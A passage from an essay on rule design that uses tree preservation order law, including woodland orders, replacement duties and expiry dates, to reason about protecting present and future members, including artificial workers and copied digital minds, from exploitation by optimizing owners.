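The authority can also fail to update the list. The government advises regular reviews but sets no timetable, and several respondents to the Welsh consultation worried that councils lacked the resources. An owner who benefits from an outdated list does not have to lobby anyone if the council never updates it.

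A renewal announced in advance gives an optimizer a last chance to harm newcomers lawfully. If an owner learned that the authority would protect his beech next month, he could fell it this month. An English tree preservation order therefore takes effect on the day the authority makes it, and people can object afterwards. The law still in force in Wales also allows an order to wait for confirmation, but authorities rarely do this because the owner might fell the trees first.

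In *conservation areas*, which are places of special architectural or historic interest, anyone who plans to fell a tree that no order covers must usually give the authority six weeks' notice. This gives the authority time to make an order, so it can update its list when a threat appears, without waiting for a fixed date. The village could likewise require notice of anything that might injure an unlisted resident.

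This works only if the council responds within the six weeks. Otherwise, the owner may fell the tree at any time within two years of giving notice. Trees with trunks up to 75 millimetres across are exempt, so an owner who expects a problem can remove a tree while it is young. A company with a thousand artificial workers could send the council a thousand notices at once.

An optimizer may also try to influence who goes on the new list. If the list only protects its members from injury, the quarry company will want it short. It might argue that its workers feel nothing, or move them out of the village on the day of the count. If the list gives its members votes, the company will want its own supporters on it, and each renewal will cause the same rush before the deadline that a timestamp on an extrapolation base would cause. An authority confirming a tree order can remove trees from it but should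 not add any. This rule prevents last-minute additions, but not pressure for removals.

### Woodland orders

A *woodland order* is a tracking rule. It covers every tree in the wood, including those that grow or are planted after the order is made. This mattered in a dispute over a cement works beside the River Medway in Kent. The works had closed in 1939, and trees had gradually taken over the site. Palm Developments bought it in 2001 and applied to use it as a commercial wharf. The local council made a woodland order in 2005.

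The company then asked for consent to remove all the scrub and every sapling less than 75 millimetres across. It said it would clear only as much as it needed for a survey. The planning inspector advised refusal, partly because a wood without saplings would disappear once the older trees died. If the order had protected only the trees alive when it was made, the company could have cleared everything that had sprouted since 2005 without consent, then waited for the older trees to die.

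In *Palm Developments Ltd v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government*, the company's barrister argued before the High Court that a tree preservation order cannot protect trees that do not yet exist. Orders for single trees and groups covered only existing trees, and he saw no logical reason to treat woodlands differently. The judge, Cranston (2009), found nothing illogical in protecting future trees. If a woodland order covered only existing trees, the authority would have to keep making new orders at uncertain intervals as those trees died, and he did not think the legislation could sensibly mean that.

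A tracking rule makes dates irrelevant, but people then argue over definitions, as when the court had to decide what counts as a tree. Lord Denning, a senior judge, had suggested in 1976 that a tree in a woodland should be more than seven or eight inches in diameter. Cranston rejected any minimum, because the law sets size limits for felling licences and conservation areas but none for preservation orders. He left open whether snapping a branch off a sapling is an offence, and expected prosecutors to use their discretion. An optimizer has more to gain from exploiting the definition than a careless walker does. If the village rule protected whatever passed a test for feeling pain, the company could design workers that suffer but narrowly fail the test.

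Woodland orders also protect individual trees less firmly. The authority must consent to felling that accords with good forestry practice, unless consent would fail to maintain the woodland's special character. The Welsh Government describes an arguable presumption in favour of consent in woodlands and a presumption against it elsewhere. This makes sense for a wood, which can survive the loss of any one tree, but the same approach would be disastrous for people. A rule that "the village shall survive" would allow the company to kill villagers as long as others replaced them, whereas "every villager shall be safe, whoever the villagers are" protects each newcomer.

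### Creating members

The main weakness of a tracking rule is that people can create members to gain votes or resources. This is easier with software, which can be copied very quickly, than with a wood, which takes years to grow. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman argue that institutions designed for slow human reproduction, such as one vote per person and public support for those in need, would have to change if minds could multiply by copying.

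Copies of a single mind would outnumber the world's 8.2 billion people after 33 doublings. At one doubling a day, this would take about a month, if there were enough computers to run them all. In the village, ten copies could claim half of a fund that the villagers share equally with every other protected being.

People can abuse even a plain ban on injury if new members are easy to make. Suppose deleting a sentient program counts as killing it. A rival could then install a thousand such programs on the quarry company's computers, and the company would not be allowed to delete them. The earlier argument that a new member burdens the neighbours little under such a ban holds for children, but not for software that anybody can install to obstruct others.

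One solution is to track newcomers for some purposes only. The rule could protect every copy from injury but make all copies of one mind share one vote and one claim on the fund, so that copying would bring no extra influence. But the council would need to know which minds descend from which, and an owner could edit each copy slightly and present it as a newcomer, so loss of identification would return. Another solution is to make whoever creates a mind pay for its upkeep. This would protect the fund, but a rich creator could still buy votes by creating more minds.

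### A duty to replace

*Replacement of trees* (2022), section 206 of the 1990 Act, requires an owner whose protected tree has been unlawfully removed to plant another of an appropriate size and species in the same place as soon as they reasonably can. Outside woodlands, the same duty applies after the removal of a protected tree that was dead or immediately dangerous. The original preservation order then covers the new tree, which in effect counts as the old one's counterpart even if the two share only their location.

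If the rule also covers replacements, an owner who hopes to build where an old oak stands will have to plant another tree there when he removes the dead one, and if he sells the land, the duty passes to the buyer. He therefore has much less to gain by waiting for the oak to die. New York similarly reduced what landlords could gain by waiting for tenants to leave when it abolished vacancy decontrol.

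Replacement also suits places where tracking would achieve little. A lone oak in a front garden will probably have no successors, because somebody mows the seedlings. The government also says woodland orders are unlikely to be appropriate in gardens. A wood can renew itself, so the owner does not have to replace trees that die naturally. But a woodland order does not make seedlings grow, and if deer eat them all, the order will protect an ageing wood until no trees are left.

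The duty to replant has gaps. If the authority consents to a felling on condition that the owner replants, the old order does not automatically protect the new tree, so the authority may have to vary the order to include it. The authority can also excuse an owner from the duty altogether. Ignoring a replacement notice is not an offence, although the authority can go onto the land, plant the tree and recover the cost. In the Welsh consultation, 13 of the 32 respondents to the question disagreed with protecting replacement trees by a new order instead of extending the old one. The Welsh Government has not said which option it will choose.

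A larger drawback is that replacement treats members as interchangeable. A sapling is poor compensation for a 300-year-old oak, which is one reason to punish illegal felling as well as require a replacement tree. Replacement is plainly unacceptable as a remedy for killing people. A quarry company that killed a villager could not make amends by paying for a baby, and a rule that required nothing more would put the replaceability argument into law.

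The duty to replace fits jobs better than people. In 1974 New York's printers could have asked their employers to replace each printer who retired. This would have kept places open for successors, but the publishers would have had to go on paying for work that machines could do. A company that has to replace each artificial worker it loses will also prefer replacements that need as little as possible. Rules for replacing trees limit this kind of choice by requiring an appropriate size and species, and a rule for artificial workers would need a similar requirement.

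### An expiry date

An expiry date makes people decide whether they still want the rule. A new tree order lapses after six months unless the authority confirms it, so an emergency decision cannot become permanent through neglect. An expiry date would also free the village from its old instruction about the meadow.

A fixed end date gives an optimizer more to gain by waiting out a protective rule. Suppose the council adds Jefferson's 19-year limit to a snapshot rule whose cohort has a half-life of 40 years. In the proportional cost model, the total cost to the optimizer is then v(1 − e^(−(ρ+λ)T)) / (ρ + λ), where T = 19. The limit lowers this cost, as a share of the cost of a permanent rule, from 74 to 54 per cent at a discount rate of 5 per cent, from 37 to 15 per cent at 1 per cent, and from 5.5 to 1.6 per cent at 0.1 per cent. About 72 per cent of the cohort would still be alive when the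 rule ended.

The council could instead let the rule expire when the last listed villager dies, so that no living member loses protection. But a rule may contain other clauses that still have an effect, such as the order that forbade later generations to extend the protection to themselves. A drafter can give the clauses different lifetimes. The ban on injury should last as long as anyone it protects is alive, while a clause that prevents amendment should expire early, when enough of the cohort are still alive to help decide what replaces it.
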